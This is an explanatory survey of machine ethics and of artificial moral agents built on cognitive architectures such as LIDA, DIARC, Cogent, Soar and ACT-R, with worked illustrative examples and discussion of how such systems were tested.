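# Artificial moral agents built on cognitive architectures: how they work, how explainable they are, and how they are tested

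## What is an artificial moral agent, and what does a cognitive architecture contribute?

An artificial moral agent is a robot or program built to take moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do. The term does not imply that the agent is conscious or responsible for what it does. Machine ethics, the field that tries to build such agents, took shape in the mid-2000s, when Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, described the task as getting artificial agents to "act as if they were moral agents". The three disagreed about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind, but agreed that engineers could work on acceptable behaviour without settling that question.

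Some researchers build artificial moral agents on a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of software parts (perception, memories, action selection, learning) meant to model a mind and carry out many different tasks. Soar, ACT-R and LIDA are among the best known, and researchers have used all three for moral decisions.

### Moor's four kinds of agent

Most machines that behave acceptably do no moral reasoning. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted them by how much of the moral reasoning the machine itself does.

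An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right amount, though nothing inside it represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent identifies the ethical information in various situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor thought such machines were still futuristic and used Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act, as his example. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (its thoughts are about things).

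The systems in this report are meant to be explicit ethical agents. Moor recommended trying to build this kind of agent because it would be sophisticated enough to matter but not so sophisticated that it might never exist.

Moor grants in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only one of degree. An agent's behaviour also doesn't show which kind it is. For example, two care robots might both refuse to tell a visitor a patient's diagnosis, one because its designer left out the command to disclose, and the other because it compared the patient's privacy with the visitor's request and decided that privacy mattered more. The visitor could not tell them apart, so *Automating Moral Reasoning* (Slavkovik, 2022) holds that classifying an agent requires access to its programming.

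*Immune moral models?* draws the border between implicit and explicit agents more strictly. It counts every agent whose designers start from a ready-made moral theory as implicit by definition, because the designers have made the unethical options unavailable to it. Most of the rule-following systems in this literature would then be implicit. But Moor calls Asimov's robots explicit even though their laws are imprinted in their brains, which counts against this reading. A more useful test is probably when the moral reasoning happens. An agent is implicit if its designer did all the reasoning beforehand, but it has some claim to be explicit if it derives a verdict for a situation its designer never listed, even if the derivation is simple.

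### Whose morality, and how it gets into the machine

According to Slavkovik, an ordinary decision serves the objectives, preferences and constraints of the agent that makes it, while a moral decision also takes into account those of others. When choosing dinner, for example, she strongly prefers meat to tofu, but she can still rank the vegan dishes higher because producing them does not make animals suffer.

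Moral theories differ on how much the interests of others should count, and in what way. In utilitarian ethics, which John Stuart Mill did much to develop, the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In duty-based (or deontological) ethics, whose main proponent is Immanuel Kant, some actions are required or forbidden whatever their results. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, is based on what a person of good character would do.

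The article *Machine Ethics* reports that builders of moral machines have drawn mainly on theories of duty and utility. They cannot simply program the correct theory, because no ethical theory is widely accepted (Dargasz, 2025, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*). Allen and colleagues note that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but moral behaviour has no clear specification.

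Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial Morality*, distinguished the strategies that the field still uses to classify designs. In a top-down design, the designer writes principles into the program. *Artificial consciousness* describes a military case in which the program checks every action against the laws of war and the rules of engagement before the robot carries it out. The designer has to decide which rules to include and what happens when two conflict.

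A bottom-up design starts without principles, and the machine learns from examples or experience, somewhat as a child does. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* presents a bottom-up model that learns human moral judgements. The paper treats adding ethical or legal rules to what the model has learned as the next stage, which would make the design a hybrid.

The choice of moral theory is separate from the choice between top-down and bottom-up design, and a cognitive architecture determines neither. *Machine Ethics* pairs top-down design with duties and bottom-up design with utility, but both pairings have counterexamples. A programmer can write "choose the action with the greatest total benefit" into a machine from the top, and Allen and colleagues list utilitarianism alongside Kant's ethics and Aristotle's virtues as theories one might implement directly. A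 machine can also learn from examples that people treat promises as binding.

### One turn of the decision cycle

Builders choose cognitive architectures partly because each step leaves something a person can trace, such as a rule that fired or a memory that was retrieved. A system that learns its own patterns, by contrast, is typically opaque even to experts (Müller, 2020, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*). Builders also value cognitive architectures for their resemblance to human thought. *NL2GenSym* (2025), which uses language models to write rules for the Soar architecture, credits Soar with both qualities, describing "interpretable, human-like decision-making".

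In an invented example of these steps, a household robot has been told to vacuum the living room this afternoon, but the family's grandmother has fallen asleep on the sofa. The account below follows *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022).

Perception first puts its results into working memory, which holds what the agent currently represents. Each item is a small fact with an object, an attribute and a value, such as "the floor's state is dusty" or "the grandmother's state is asleep". Working memory also holds the robot's current goal, a clean floor.

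A separate memory stores knowledge of how to act as production rules. A production rule has the form "if these conditions hold, do this", and it fires when working memory matches its conditions. One of the robot's rules might be "if the goal is a clean floor and the floor is dusty, start the vacuum". Another might be "if a room is occupied, clean a different room first". Both rules match this afternoon, but the robot can act on only one.

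ACT-R and Soar choose between candidate actions differently. In ACT-R, each candidate is a single rule, and the choice depends on how well the rule matches working memory and on its utility, a number that reflects the rewards that followed its earlier use. In Soar, many rules fire at once. Some propose candidate actions, called operators, and others evaluate them, for instance by preferring one to another, making one a default, or rejecting one. Both architectures select a single action, and researchers who model human behaviour estimate that selecting and applying it takes about 50 milliseconds.

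The winning action changes working memory, and may also send a command to the motors or a request to long-term memory. The request partially describes the wanted fact, and the architecture returns the best match, favouring facts that the agent has used often or recently. Then the cycle starts again. All more complex behaviour, including planning, must come from long sequences of these cycles, because the architecture has no separate component for planning. It also has no component for ethics, so developers who want a moral agent must either write the moral content as rules, facts or numbers, or add a component for it.

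Learning changes later cycles because rewards raise or lower the utilities, and because the architecture can compress several steps into one new rule. Soar creates such a rule after an impasse, which occurs when it has no candidate action or no grounds for choosing among several. It opens a subproblem, works on the choice there, and stores the result as a rule so that it can skip the reasoning next time. For example, a robot that had once reasoned about noise and sleeping people would afterwards clean the kitchen first without repeating that reasoning.

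In both architectures the utilities lie outside working memory, and no rule can inspect them or change them directly, which limits how fully an agent can account for its choices. The robot could use its rules to report that it had started the vacuum because the floor was dusty, but those rules could not look up how close the two options' utilities had been.

Not every architecture relies on rule matching in this way. In LIDA, stored associations join the current percepts, and coalitions of active content compete for a workspace of limited size. The architecture broadcasts the winning coalition to the memories and to the processes that select an action. What happens next strengthens some contents for later competitions. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compare ten of these older architectures with current language agents, which are programs that surround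 a large language model with memory, tools and control software. They find that the newer agents now have substantial parts of the same machinery, such as adaptive memory and recovery from failure, though their builders often arrived at similar solutions independently.

### Where a moral consideration can enter

The grandmother's sleep may or may not affect the robot's choice at each of several points in the cycle.

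A robot's moral reasoning can fail at perception. If its vision software labels a sleeping person "obstacle on sofa", working memory contains no sleeping person, and even the best moral rules have nothing to match. Slavkovik notes that such situational awareness is a hard problem in AI and that most computational agents receive it as ready-made data. In that case, someone has already done a good part of the moral work by deciding which features of the scene are morally relevant.

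Memory also affects the choice, because an agent can store a moral consideration and still act without using it. Suppose the family told the robot months ago that the grandmother sleeps badly at night and needs her naps. The fact is in long-term memory, but it can influence the choice only if a rule triggers its retrieval and the retrieval succeeds. Facts that the agent has hardly used have low activation, and Laird writes that facts below a certain level are never retrieved.

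The designer can also include the consideration in the values the robot uses to choose between actions. Suppose vacuuming now is worth 10, cleaning the kitchen first is worth 7, and waking someone lowers an action's value by 5. Vacuuming then drops to 5, so the robot goes to the kitchen. If there is broken glass on the carpet and a toddler in the house, vacuuming might be worth 14. It is still worth 9 after the deduction, so the robot wakes the grandmother, which most people would think right. But somebody has to choose the numbers, and with slightly different ones the robot would also wake her to vacuum up a few crumbs.

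The last opportunity comes after the agent selects an action and before it moves. The agent checks the action against its norms, which are statements that an action is required, permitted or forbidden in a given context, and blocks the action if a norm forbids it. For example, under the norm "Do not run the vacuum near a sleeping person", the agent will not vacuum there, however many crumbs are on the floor. It will not vacuum up the broken glass there either, unless the designer wrote an exception for it.

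The main systems differ in whether they rely more on vetoes, which resemble duty-based ethics, or on sums of values, which resemble utilitarian ethics. Neither method can account for a person the system has failed to perceive.

### Two aims, two standards of success

People build moral agents on cognitive architectures either to understand human moral judgement by reproducing it, including its mistakes, or to produce agents that act well. Slavkovik describes a similar division in decision theory, where the descriptive branch studies the choices agents make and the prescriptive branch studies the choices they should make.

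According to Laird, ACT-R was developed mainly to model human behaviour and Soar mainly to build capable agents, although researchers have used each for the other purpose as well. Soar can use a new rule after learning it once, which is an advantage for a working robot. But to model closely how people acquire procedures, Laird and his colleagues had to modify Soar so that it learned a rule several times before using it.

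The trolley problem shows more clearly how modelling human moral judgement differs from building an agent that acts well. In this thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes. Allen and colleagues note that people respond differently when the rescue means steering the trolley onto a track with one worker than when it means pushing a bystander off a bridge. A model of human judgement has to reproduce that difference, whether or not it is defensible. An agent that is supposed to act well needs the right answer, and its builders need an independent reason to think the answer is right.

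Moor proposed gathering evidence about a machine's ethical competence by comparing its decisions with those of humans or by asking it to justify them. He thought the justifications would be more credible evidence, because humans often disagree about ethics. That disagreement is part of what a model of human judgement should reproduce, but it is a serious obstacle to testing an agent meant to act well. A high rate of agreement with a group of people shows that the agent decides well only to the extent that the group does.

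## How do agents that check their actions against rules work?

Even when an agent recalls a moral rule in time, the rule may conflict with something else the agent is trying to do. Designers of systems built on LIDA, DIARC and Cogent handle this conflict differently. A rule is an outright veto only in the DIARC robot. In the design for LIDA, a rule competes with the impulse to act, and in Cogent it is one proposition among several and can lose to the others.

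### LIDA: rules that compete with impulses

Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010), in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, described how LIDA could make moral decisions without any component built for ethics. They argued that many moral decisions need only the mechanisms an agent already uses for other decisions. LIDA grew out of IDA, a working program that finds new postings for US sailors at the end of a tour of duty.

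Each LIDA cycle takes about 300 milliseconds, but cycles overlap, so according to LIDA humans go through five to ten a second. Feature detectors first pick out simple properties of the incoming signals and activate nodes in perceptual memory, a network whose nodes represent things such as objects, people, actions and feelings. Nodes with enough activation enter the workspace, LIDA's working memory, where they call up related memories. Small special-purpose programs called codelets combine this material into a model of the situation. Other codelets, called attention codelets, each look for one kind of content in that model and gather it into one of the coalitions that compete for the broadcast.

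The broadcast goes mainly to procedural memory, which holds schemes. A scheme is a template with a context, an action and an expected result. LIDA selects one action from the schemes whose context matches the broadcast.

Feelings are LIDA's only source of motivation. Each feeling is a node with a fixed positive or negative sign, and its activation measures its current strength. A feeling strengthens any coalition it belongs to, which makes that content more likely to win the broadcast. The feeling then adds activation to the schemes whose context includes it. An agent could therefore come to avoid hurting people without consulting a rule, because it associates cries of pain with a strong negative feeling. Wallach and colleagues think that people make almost all their decisions, including moral ones, in this way and within a single cycle.

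An agent may pick up bad values this way. Wallach and colleagues warn that negative feelings can attach automatically to anyone outside the agent's own group, which is how prejudice forms. So the design also needs principles that can correct what the agent has learned to feel.

The agent uses rules when a situation seems new and it deliberates over many cycles. Wallach and colleagues drew this part of the design from the psychologist William James's 1890 description of deliberate choice as an exchange among ideas that propose an action, object to it or support it. Their example is an office worker who is used to Adobe Photoshop at work and feels an urge to copy it onto a home computer.

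An attention codelet acting as proposer wins the broadcast with the idea of copying the program. This triggers a deliberation scheme, which writes the proposal into the workspace and starts a timer. If the timer runs out before anything else happens, the agent will very probably copy the program. But the worker's memory associates copying with stealing, so the proposal triggers retrieval of the rule "thou shalt not steal" from semantic memory, the store of general knowledge. An objector codelet builds a coalition around the idea that copying Photoshop would be stealing. When this coalition wins a later broadcast, the timer stops and resets. A supporter may then point out that most of the work at home would benefit the company, which restarts the timer, and the exchange continues.

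Objections and timer restarts could go on indefinitely, so the design limits them in two ways. A codelet's activation drops a little each time its idea is broadcast, and the timer runs for less time after each restart. Suppose the timer first runs for ten cycles and loses two with each restart. After four restarts, it runs for only two cycles, so an objection that needs three to win a broadcast will come too late.

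Whether a rule stops a proposed action depends on how strongly each is activated and how much time the agent has. A strongly activated rule outlasts a weak proposal and forces the agent to look for one that meets the objection. But a strong proposal will eventually overcome a weak objection, and a deadline can force a decision before the agent has answered every objection. Wallach and colleagues accept this because moral deliberation seldom answers every objection, even when there is plenty of time. The mechanism is quite plausible as an account of how people talk themselves into pirating software. But it is a serious weakness in an agent that is supposed to act well, because the designer cannot guarantee that a rule against stealing or killing will hold when the impulse is strong and time is short.

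With practice, an agent can come to follow a rule almost automatically. An agent that has often applied the rule against stealing to software may form a new node in perceptual memory, roughly "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it", with links to negative feelings. Once the node is strong enough, it inhibits the proposers directly, and the agent stops considering making unlicensed copies. Practice can also make copying automatic where it is allowed. For example, some licenses let one user install a program both at the office and at home. An agent that often meets this case can learn to copy the program in a single cycle, if it has approved the action by deliberation at least once.

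LIDA would also try out actions in imagination before taking them. Wallach and colleagues give the example of an architect designing a house for a wooded lot while trying to save as many trees as possible. The architect builds one floor plan after another in the workspace and compares them by functional, aesthetic and moral criteria. After a real action, a codelet compares the result with the prediction, and a mismatch strengthens or weakens that behaviour.

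Wallach and colleagues call LIDA "morally neutral" and say that a LIDA agent might well act on strongly reinforced impulses without considering what others need. Someone would still have to design attention codelets that respond to morally relevant information, such as the facial expression of a person affected by the action. LIDA had no theory of mind, meaning it could not represent what other people believe and intend. It was also unclear whether a number representing a good or bad feeling could influence a decision as fully as a felt emotion does in humans.

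Only parts of LIDA were running in 2010, and Wallach and colleagues reported no test of the moral design. They said nobody could tell whether a complete LIDA would have the moral acumen it needed without building and testing it.

### CareBot: the part of the LIDA design that runs

Five years later, Madl and Franklin (2015) described a much smaller agent in *Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture*, a chapter of Trappl's *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems*. They put off implementing a full ethical theory. A utilitarian agent, for instance, would have to simulate the feelings of everyone its action affects, which soon takes too much computation. They proposed making the moral problem smaller by limiting what the robot can do.

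Their agent, CareBot, is a simulated care assistant in a simple two-dimensional world with patients, a kitchen, a power outlet, food, drinks and medicine. It fetches things for elderly or disabled patients, alerts a caregiver if a patient shows no vital signs, and recharges itself. It moves slowly and carries only light objects, and its memories contain only the features and schemes its job requires. In the full proposal, rules in long-term memory would restrict its decisions further. A higher process could examine those rules by simulating the results of applying them in different scenarios, somewhat like the test in Kant's ethics, but Madl and Franklin considered this intractable with the computing power and models they had.

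Limits on speed and strength work even when the agent's reasoning fails, but they don't prevent every kind of harm. For example, a slow robot with a weak arm can still hand someone the wrong pills. According to *Moral competency in autonomous agents*, built-in precautions prevent harm in the cases the designers considered, but designers can't imagine every way people will use a robot.

In the moral decision that Madl and Franklin work through, CareBot has brought food to one patient and is standing next to them when another patient calls out. Perceptual memory identifies the nearby patient, the food, the call and the full battery, and the workspace also holds the current goal of delivering the meal. Attention codelets then form at least two coalitions, one containing the nearby patient and the goal, and another containing the call and the patient who made it. The winning coalition is broadcast,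 and the schemes that match it become candidates for action.

To use invented numbers, if the meal's coalition had an activation of 0.6 and an ordinary call's had 0.4, CareBot would hand over the food first. If an emergency detector raised a medical call's activation to 0.9, CareBot would go to the caller instead. Madl and Franklin write that the meal would "presumably" win over an ordinary call. They explain how the program should behave but give no measurements of how it did.

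CareBot does not use a rule about emergencies in this process. Its designers decided beforehand that an emergency should outrank a meal, and they would build that priority into how much activation the detector passes on. In this decision, CareBot is closer to Moor's implicit agents than to his explicit ones, because it only compares two strengths that somebody else set.

Madl and Franklin consider a harder case, in which a diabetic patient asks for a high-sugar dessert. A designer could link high-sugar food to a "concern" node, and a strong enough feeling of concern would lead CareBot to alert a caregiver instead of handing over the dessert. If no human were available, the robot would have to weigh the patient's right to choose against the danger to their health. This requires the deliberation that Wallach and colleagues designed, which LIDA did not yet have. The table lists the parts of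 the design and their state in 2015, as Madl and Franklin describe it.

| Part of the LIDA design | State in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Choosing an action within one cycle | Runs in the simulation |
| Vision and hearing | Simplified, with input copied from the simulated world |
| Moral rules in long-term memory | Not implemented |
| Deliberation by proposers and objectors | Not implemented in LIDA, though its predecessor IDA had it |
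| Trying out actions in imagination | Too undeveloped to compare two options |
| Reflection on the rules themselves | Beyond what the software supports |

A LIDA agent would use stored rules and deliberation to check its actions, but neither was running in CareBot. CareBot is evidence that LIDA's single-cycle decisions can control a simple simulated carer, but it provides no evidence about the mechanism in the Photoshop example.

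Madl and Franklin also proposed testing such agents with a method adapted from software engineering. Before adding a function, the developers write short simulated situations and list the acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. For a patient who has fallen, the acceptable outcomes include calling for help at once and checking for injuries. The developers then rerun every test after every change. Suppose they later teach the robot to recharge when its battery is low. If it now goes to recharge while the patient lies on the floor, the old test fails and the developers know what to repair. Legal cases and UNESCO's casebooks on bioethics could supply the situations. A robot in service could also switch itself off as soon as it failed a test. Madl and Franklin report no results from such a set of tests, and passing it would show acceptable behavior only in the situations that someone had thought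 to include.

### DIARC: the place decides which norms apply

In the Photoshop example, a rule has to win a competition before it can affect the action. *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* (Jackson and colleagues, 2021) presents a robot whose rules have more authority. It runs on DIARC (Distributed, Integrated, Affect, Reflection, Cognition), an architecture for robots that have to operate on their own for long periods. The physical robot's job was to enforce social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic by entering rooms and photographing the people inside. *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reviews nine systems of this kind, describes the robot's parts and how it was tested.

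Photographing people in a seminar room is acceptable for this purpose. In a washroom it violates their privacy, even though the command, the camera and the reason for the picture are all the same. A norm that mentioned only the action would therefore be either too strict or too lax. The norms of Jackson and colleagues recommend or forbid an action in a particular environment, and the robot treats any violation as immoral. One could write the relevant norm as

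in(washroom) → forbidden(photograph people)

The part on the left is the context, the condition under which the norm applies. While the robot is in a corridor, this condition is false and the norm doesn't affect what the robot does. The condition becomes true when the robot's place recognition detects a washroom. The robot has a sensor that captures its surroundings in three dimensions, a laser sensor for navigation, and software for understanding spoken or written commands. It uses these to work out what someone wants and where it would have to do it.

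The robot then needs a plan. A task planner has a list of actions, each with its required conditions and effects, and searches for a sequence that leads from the current situation to the goal. A planner is norm-aware if the search also takes norms into account. There are several ways to do this, and the following example simplifies one of them.

Suppose a robot's goal is to photograph everyone in a given room. For a seminar room, its planner finds a short sequence of actions: go to the room, enter, and take the photograph. The same sequence is physically possible for a washroom, but a norm removes "photograph people" from the actions the planner may use there, so the search finds no plan. To find out why, the planner can search again without the norm. If it now finds a plan, the norm was the obstacle, and the robot can truthfully say that it is able to take the picture but is not allowed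 to. If this search also fails, something else is preventing the photograph, perhaps a locked door.

If the robot checks its whole plan, rather than each action just before performing it, it can discover the problem while it is still in the corridor, before it has entered the washroom and alarmed anybody. It can also look for a permissible way to reach the goal. If it only had to find out how many people were in the washroom, and could count them as they came out, the planner might find that solution. A veto at the last moment would leave the robot inside the washroom with no alternative plan.

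Jackson and colleagues wanted the robot to explain its refusals because people will not accept robots in shared spaces unless the robots respect human norms, and because an unexplained refusal can mislead people. Someone who hears only "no" might conclude that the camera is broken or that the robot considers all photography wrong. Giving the washroom as the reason prevents both mistakes, although it does not show that the norm is a good one.

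Hajdas reports that the test counted as an ethical success if the robot refused to take the picture in the washroom. Jackson and colleagues also examined the robot's logs to see whether it could propose a plan or justify its disobedience. They concluded that they had built a norm-aware planner that gives a robot context-sensitive moral cognition. The demonstration shows that place recognition, norms and planning can work together on a physical robot, which the CareBot work did not show. However, the moral content was very simple, and a test in a single private setting is weak evidence of how such a robot would behave elsewhere.

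The weak point of the design is probably place recognition. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* suggests an experiment in which a robot has only one simple ethical rule, so any unethical behaviour must come from how it forms the rule's inputs. The washroom robot is close to this setup. If it mistakes a tiled washroom for a kitchen, it will photograph the people there without recording a violation. The opposite mistake would make it refuse to do its job in the kitchen.

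Even with perfect recognition, a robot could still violate someone's privacy, because the type of room is only a rough guide to what people there may reasonably expect. An office becomes private when someone closes the door to change for a run. A robot that knew only the type of room would photograph that person. To prevent this, its designers would have to add further conditions, such as whether anyone is undressed, and the robot would have to perceive each one. According to Hajdas, the additions Jackson and colleagues wanted included refusals whose politeness suits the context, better navigation around groups of people, and more DIARC components for analysing norms.

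### Cogent: rules as parts of a coherent whole

Following the washroom norm means giving up little, since nobody would suffer much without a photograph. Rules are harder to apply when following one means giving up something important. *A Cognitive Architecture for Verifiable System Ethics via Explainable Autonomy* (Yilmaz and Sivaraj, 2019) presented Cogent, a platform for building agents that can face such conflicts. A programmer uses a special-purpose language to describe how the agent perceives and deliberates, and the deliberation is based on a theory of cognitive coherence.

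According to theories of this kind, a person who makes up their mind looks for the set of beliefs, aims and actions that fits together best. Paul Thagard, a philosopher, gave the idea a precise form. Propositions that support each other have a positive link, and propositions that conflict have a negative one. The agent has to accept or reject each proposition. It satisfies a positive link by accepting both propositions or rejecting both, and it satisfies a negative link by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each link has a weight, and the coherence of a decision is the sum of the weights of the links it satisfies:

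coherence = w₁ + w₂ + … (one term for each satisfied link)

The best decision is the one with the highest total.

An invented example illustrates coherence in general, though its links and numbers do not come from Cogent. A drone can attack a target that is about to kill many people, but civilians are nearby. The network has four propositions: "launch the strike", "hold fire", "never kill civilians" and "save as many lives as possible".

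The drone cannot both strike and hold fire, so these two options have a negative link with a weight of 5. The duty not to kill civilians supports holding fire with a weight of 3, and the aim of saving lives supports the strike with the same weight. Each principle also has a value of its own, which is added to a decision's score if the decision accepts that principle. For a duty-based agent, this value is 4 for the duty and 1 for the aim.

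This agent holds fire because its best total is 15 if it does so and 13 if it strikes. If it holds fire, it gets 5 for choosing only one of the two actions, 4 for accepting the duty, and 3 for combining the duty with holding fire. It gets another 3 for rejecting both the strike and the aim of saving as many lives as possible, because a positive link is also satisfied when the agent rejects both ends. If it strikes, it gets 5 for choosing only one action, 4 for accepting the duty, 1 for accepting the aim, and 3 for combining the aim with the strike, but it breaks the link between the duty and holding fire.

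A utilitarian agent can use the same network if the designer swaps the two standings, making the aim worth 4 and the duty 1. The best total for striking is then 15 and the best for holding fire is 13, so the agent reaches the opposite decision from the same facts and launches the strike.

Other considerations in this network can outweigh the duty, even for the duty-based agent. Suppose that many more lives are at stake, so the designer raises the aim's worth from 1 to 4 and the link between the aim and the strike from 3 to 4, but leaves the duty's own worth at 4. Striking then scores 17 and holding fire 16, so the agent strikes while still accepting "never kill civilians". Defenders of coherence can say that moral judgement works this way, since most people think that a duty may give way when the stakes are high enough. To make the rule hold whatever happened, a designer would have to give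 it a weight that nothing else in the network could match, or remove the forbidden action from the network, as a norm removes photography from the washroom robot's plans.

A computer can try all 16 combinations of the four propositions in this network, but thirty propositions would have more than a billion, so programs usually let the network settle instead. Each proposition has an activation between −1 and 1, which rises when propositions that support it are active and falls when propositions that conflict with it are. For example, "hold fire" might have an activation of 0.10, a link of 0.3 to a duty with activation 0.4, and a link of −0.5 to a strike with activation 0.1. It gains 0.12 from the duty and loses 0.05 to the strike, a net input of 0.07. With a standard updating formula and a decay of 5 per cent per step, its activation rises to about 0.16. The program repeats this for every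 proposition until the values stop changing, and the agent accepts the propositions that end up above zero. This method is fast, but it can settle on a good combination that isn't the best one.

Yilmaz and Sivaraj tried Cogent on a scenario much like the one in the illustration. Hajdas describes it as a lethal drone strike that may kill civilians but would bring a large benefit in utilitarian terms. They used two agents, one that reasoned from duties and one that reasoned from utility. Hajdas reports that developers can express either kind of moral agent in Cogent and watch how it reasons. Engineers follow the deliberation in a visual display while the simulation runs, which helps them find mistakes, but only if someone notices that something looks wrong.

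Yilmaz and Sivaraj acknowledged that the testing of autonomous systems was still at an early stage. Cogent's language also had no type checking, an automatic test that catches errors such as a name where the program needs a number. An agent's verdict can depend on two weights, so an undetected error of this kind could change whom it would kill.

They also wanted future agents to evaluate competing ethical models and choose between them. Such an agent would not be limited to the theory its programmer preferred, but the programmer would still have to give it a standard for choosing.

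## How do agents that weigh outcomes, needs or desires work?

Madl and Franklin did not settle what CareBot should do if a diabetic patient asked for a sugary dessert and no human was there to consult. A robot with a strict rule about diets would refuse, but one that weighs outcomes might bring the dessert, refuse, or offer something healthier, depending on what it expects to happen and how much weight it gives each result.

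### Soar: a score for every answer to a request

*Application of Soar Cognitive Agent Based on Utilitarian Ethics Theory for Home Service Robots* (Van Dang and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent built on Soar that faces a very similar choice. According to Hajdas, the robot exists only in a computer simulation, where family members ask it for food. The agent receives health data with each run. It obeys a request, refuses it, or partly obeys by suggesting a different food, depending on which option has the highest utility.

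Hajdas describes the robot's ethics as utilitarian and inspired by Asimov's three laws, but the two are in tension. Asimov ranked his laws so that a robot must obey orders only when this harms no human, whereas a utilitarian calculation could let an order outweigh an injury.

The following numbers are invented. A grandfather with diabetes asks for a slice of cake, and the robot can bring it, offer a bowl of fruit or refuse. The designer scores each option for the pleasure it gives him and for its effect on his health, then multiplies the health score by a weight k:

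utility = pleasure + k × health

| Option | Pleasure | Health | Utility if k = 0.5 | Utility if k = 2 | Utility if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the cake | 9 | −6 | 6 | −3 | −21 |
| Offer fruit | 5 | −2 | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| Refuse | −4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The robot obeys if k is below 1, offers fruit if k is between 1 and 4.5, and refuses if k is above 4.5, even though the facts about the grandfather are the same in all three cases. Once k is fixed, health data also affect the decision. With k at 2, a healthy grandson whose health scores are −1 for the cake and 0 for the fruit would get his cake, because the cake's total is 7 and the fruit's is 5. But the robot cannot check whether the value of k is right.

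The list of options matters as much as the weight. If the designer had forgotten to include the fruit, the robot with k = 2 would score the cake at −3 and refusing at −4, so it would bring the diabetic man the cake.

Van Dang and colleagues counted a run as successful if the agent ranked the available actions and chose the highest-scoring one. This shows that the program calculates the scores and acts on them. A robot with any value of k would pass, even if it fed the grandfather cake every day. Hajdas found that the paper described the implementation but drew no further conclusions and did not discuss its limits. Van Dang and colleagues did propose adding duties to the utilities, which could stop the robot from breaking a medical restriction for the sake of pleasure.

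The home robot decides about a request before it starts work, but the agents in *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) can depart from a task on moral grounds while carrying it out. Each agent breaks its task into smaller tasks, and repair rules change this structure as the work goes on. For example, if an agent delivering a radio came across an injured hiker, a repair rule could put "give first aid" ahead of the remaining steps.

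*Moral Rebel Agents* compares five designs in a small simulated search-and-rescue world: an amoral agent, a utilitarian one, one based on duties, one that combines duties with utility, and one called "dutiful". The five agents behaved very differently. This comparison is more informative than the home robot's test because it shows how changing the moral reasoning changes what an agent does. However, the repair rules are specific to the search-and-rescue world, so a developer would have to write new ones for an agent that works in a kitchen.

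### Winfield's robots: simulating each action before taking it

In the cake example, the designer supplied the outcomes and their scores, but a robot among moving people has to predict the outcomes itself. From 2014 onwards, the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues built robots that do this with an internal simulator, which they called a consequence engine. It supplements a robot's ordinary controller and does not depend on a general architecture such as Soar.

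The robot first copies the current positions and movements of everyone nearby into the simulator. It then simulates each action it could take, such as driving on, stopping or turning left, a short way into the future to see where everyone ends up. It scores each result for danger to the human and to itself, and the controller uses these scores to choose a movement. A moment later, the robot repeats the process with fresh information.

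Winfield's team tested the idea with small wheeled robots on a table-sized floor, where other robots stood in for humans and one area counted as a hole. Suppose the robot is driving to its goal while a "human" heads for the hole. As an illustrative scoring, let a human in the hole count as 10 units of danger and a near-collision as 2. If the robot drives on or stops, the simulated human falls in, so both options score 10. If it crosses the human's path, there is a near-collision but the human turns aside, so that option scores 2. The robot therefore leaves its route and heads the human off. If the human had been walking somewhere safe, driving on would have scored 0, and the robot would have continued to its goal.

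This robot works out the danger of each situation from a few general facts about movement, so it does not need a rule about holes that covers every direction of approach. In this respect it goes further than CareBot, whose designers had to decide beforehand which kind of call took priority over a meal. But this robot's predictions are only as accurate as its model of people. If the simulator assumes that people keep walking in a straight line, the robot will block someone who has seen the hole and is about to turn.

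The physical robot could intercept a single stand-in human in danger. When the team sent two towards the hole at once, the robot sometimes saved one and occasionally both, but in many runs it turned from one to the other until both had fallen in.

The robot's moral principle already ranked saving either human above saving neither. It got stuck because it compared its options afresh in every round and gave no weight to the choice it had just made. If rescuing the left-hand human scores 5.1 and rescuing the right-hand one 5.0, the robot turns left. By the next round both humans have moved a little, the scores have swapped, and it turns right. A designer could prevent this by making the robot keep to its choice unless another option is better by, say, a whole point. The robot would then save one of them, although which one might depend on a tiny difference in the first round. It would also be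 slower to switch when there was a good reason to.

Winfield later worked with Dieter Vanderelst on an architecture that puts simulation and evaluation in a separate ethical layer on top of the robot's usual controller. A developer can then change how the robot evaluates outcomes without changing how it walks or sees. The separate layer also makes misuse easy, because if someone reversed the sign of the danger score, the robot could use the same predictions to steer people into the hole.

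### ACT-R: a storytelling robot with needs

A robot that talks to people affects them mainly by changing their beliefs, which a simulator cannot easily predict. *A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R* (Augello, Città and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot called InfoRob that acts on needs instead of predicted outcomes. InfoRob talks with people and tries to make them more willing to follow COVID-19 rules and get vaccinated. The model is meant to run on a physical robot, but pandemic restrictions kept visitors out of the laboratory, so people talked to an animated version on the web.

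A need becomes active when some value, such as the user's intention to wear a mask, is lower than the agent expects. The agent then chooses something to say that should close the gap. InfoRob starts every conversation with an unsatisfied social need, so it greets the user and introduces itself. It then has two cognitive needs, which are to find out what the user knows about COVID-19 and whether the user intends to follow the rules. If the user knows little, InfoRob provides information. If the user's intention is low, it develops a need to argue. InfoRob records the user's knowledge and intentions, its own current needs, and the present and previous scenes of the conversation.

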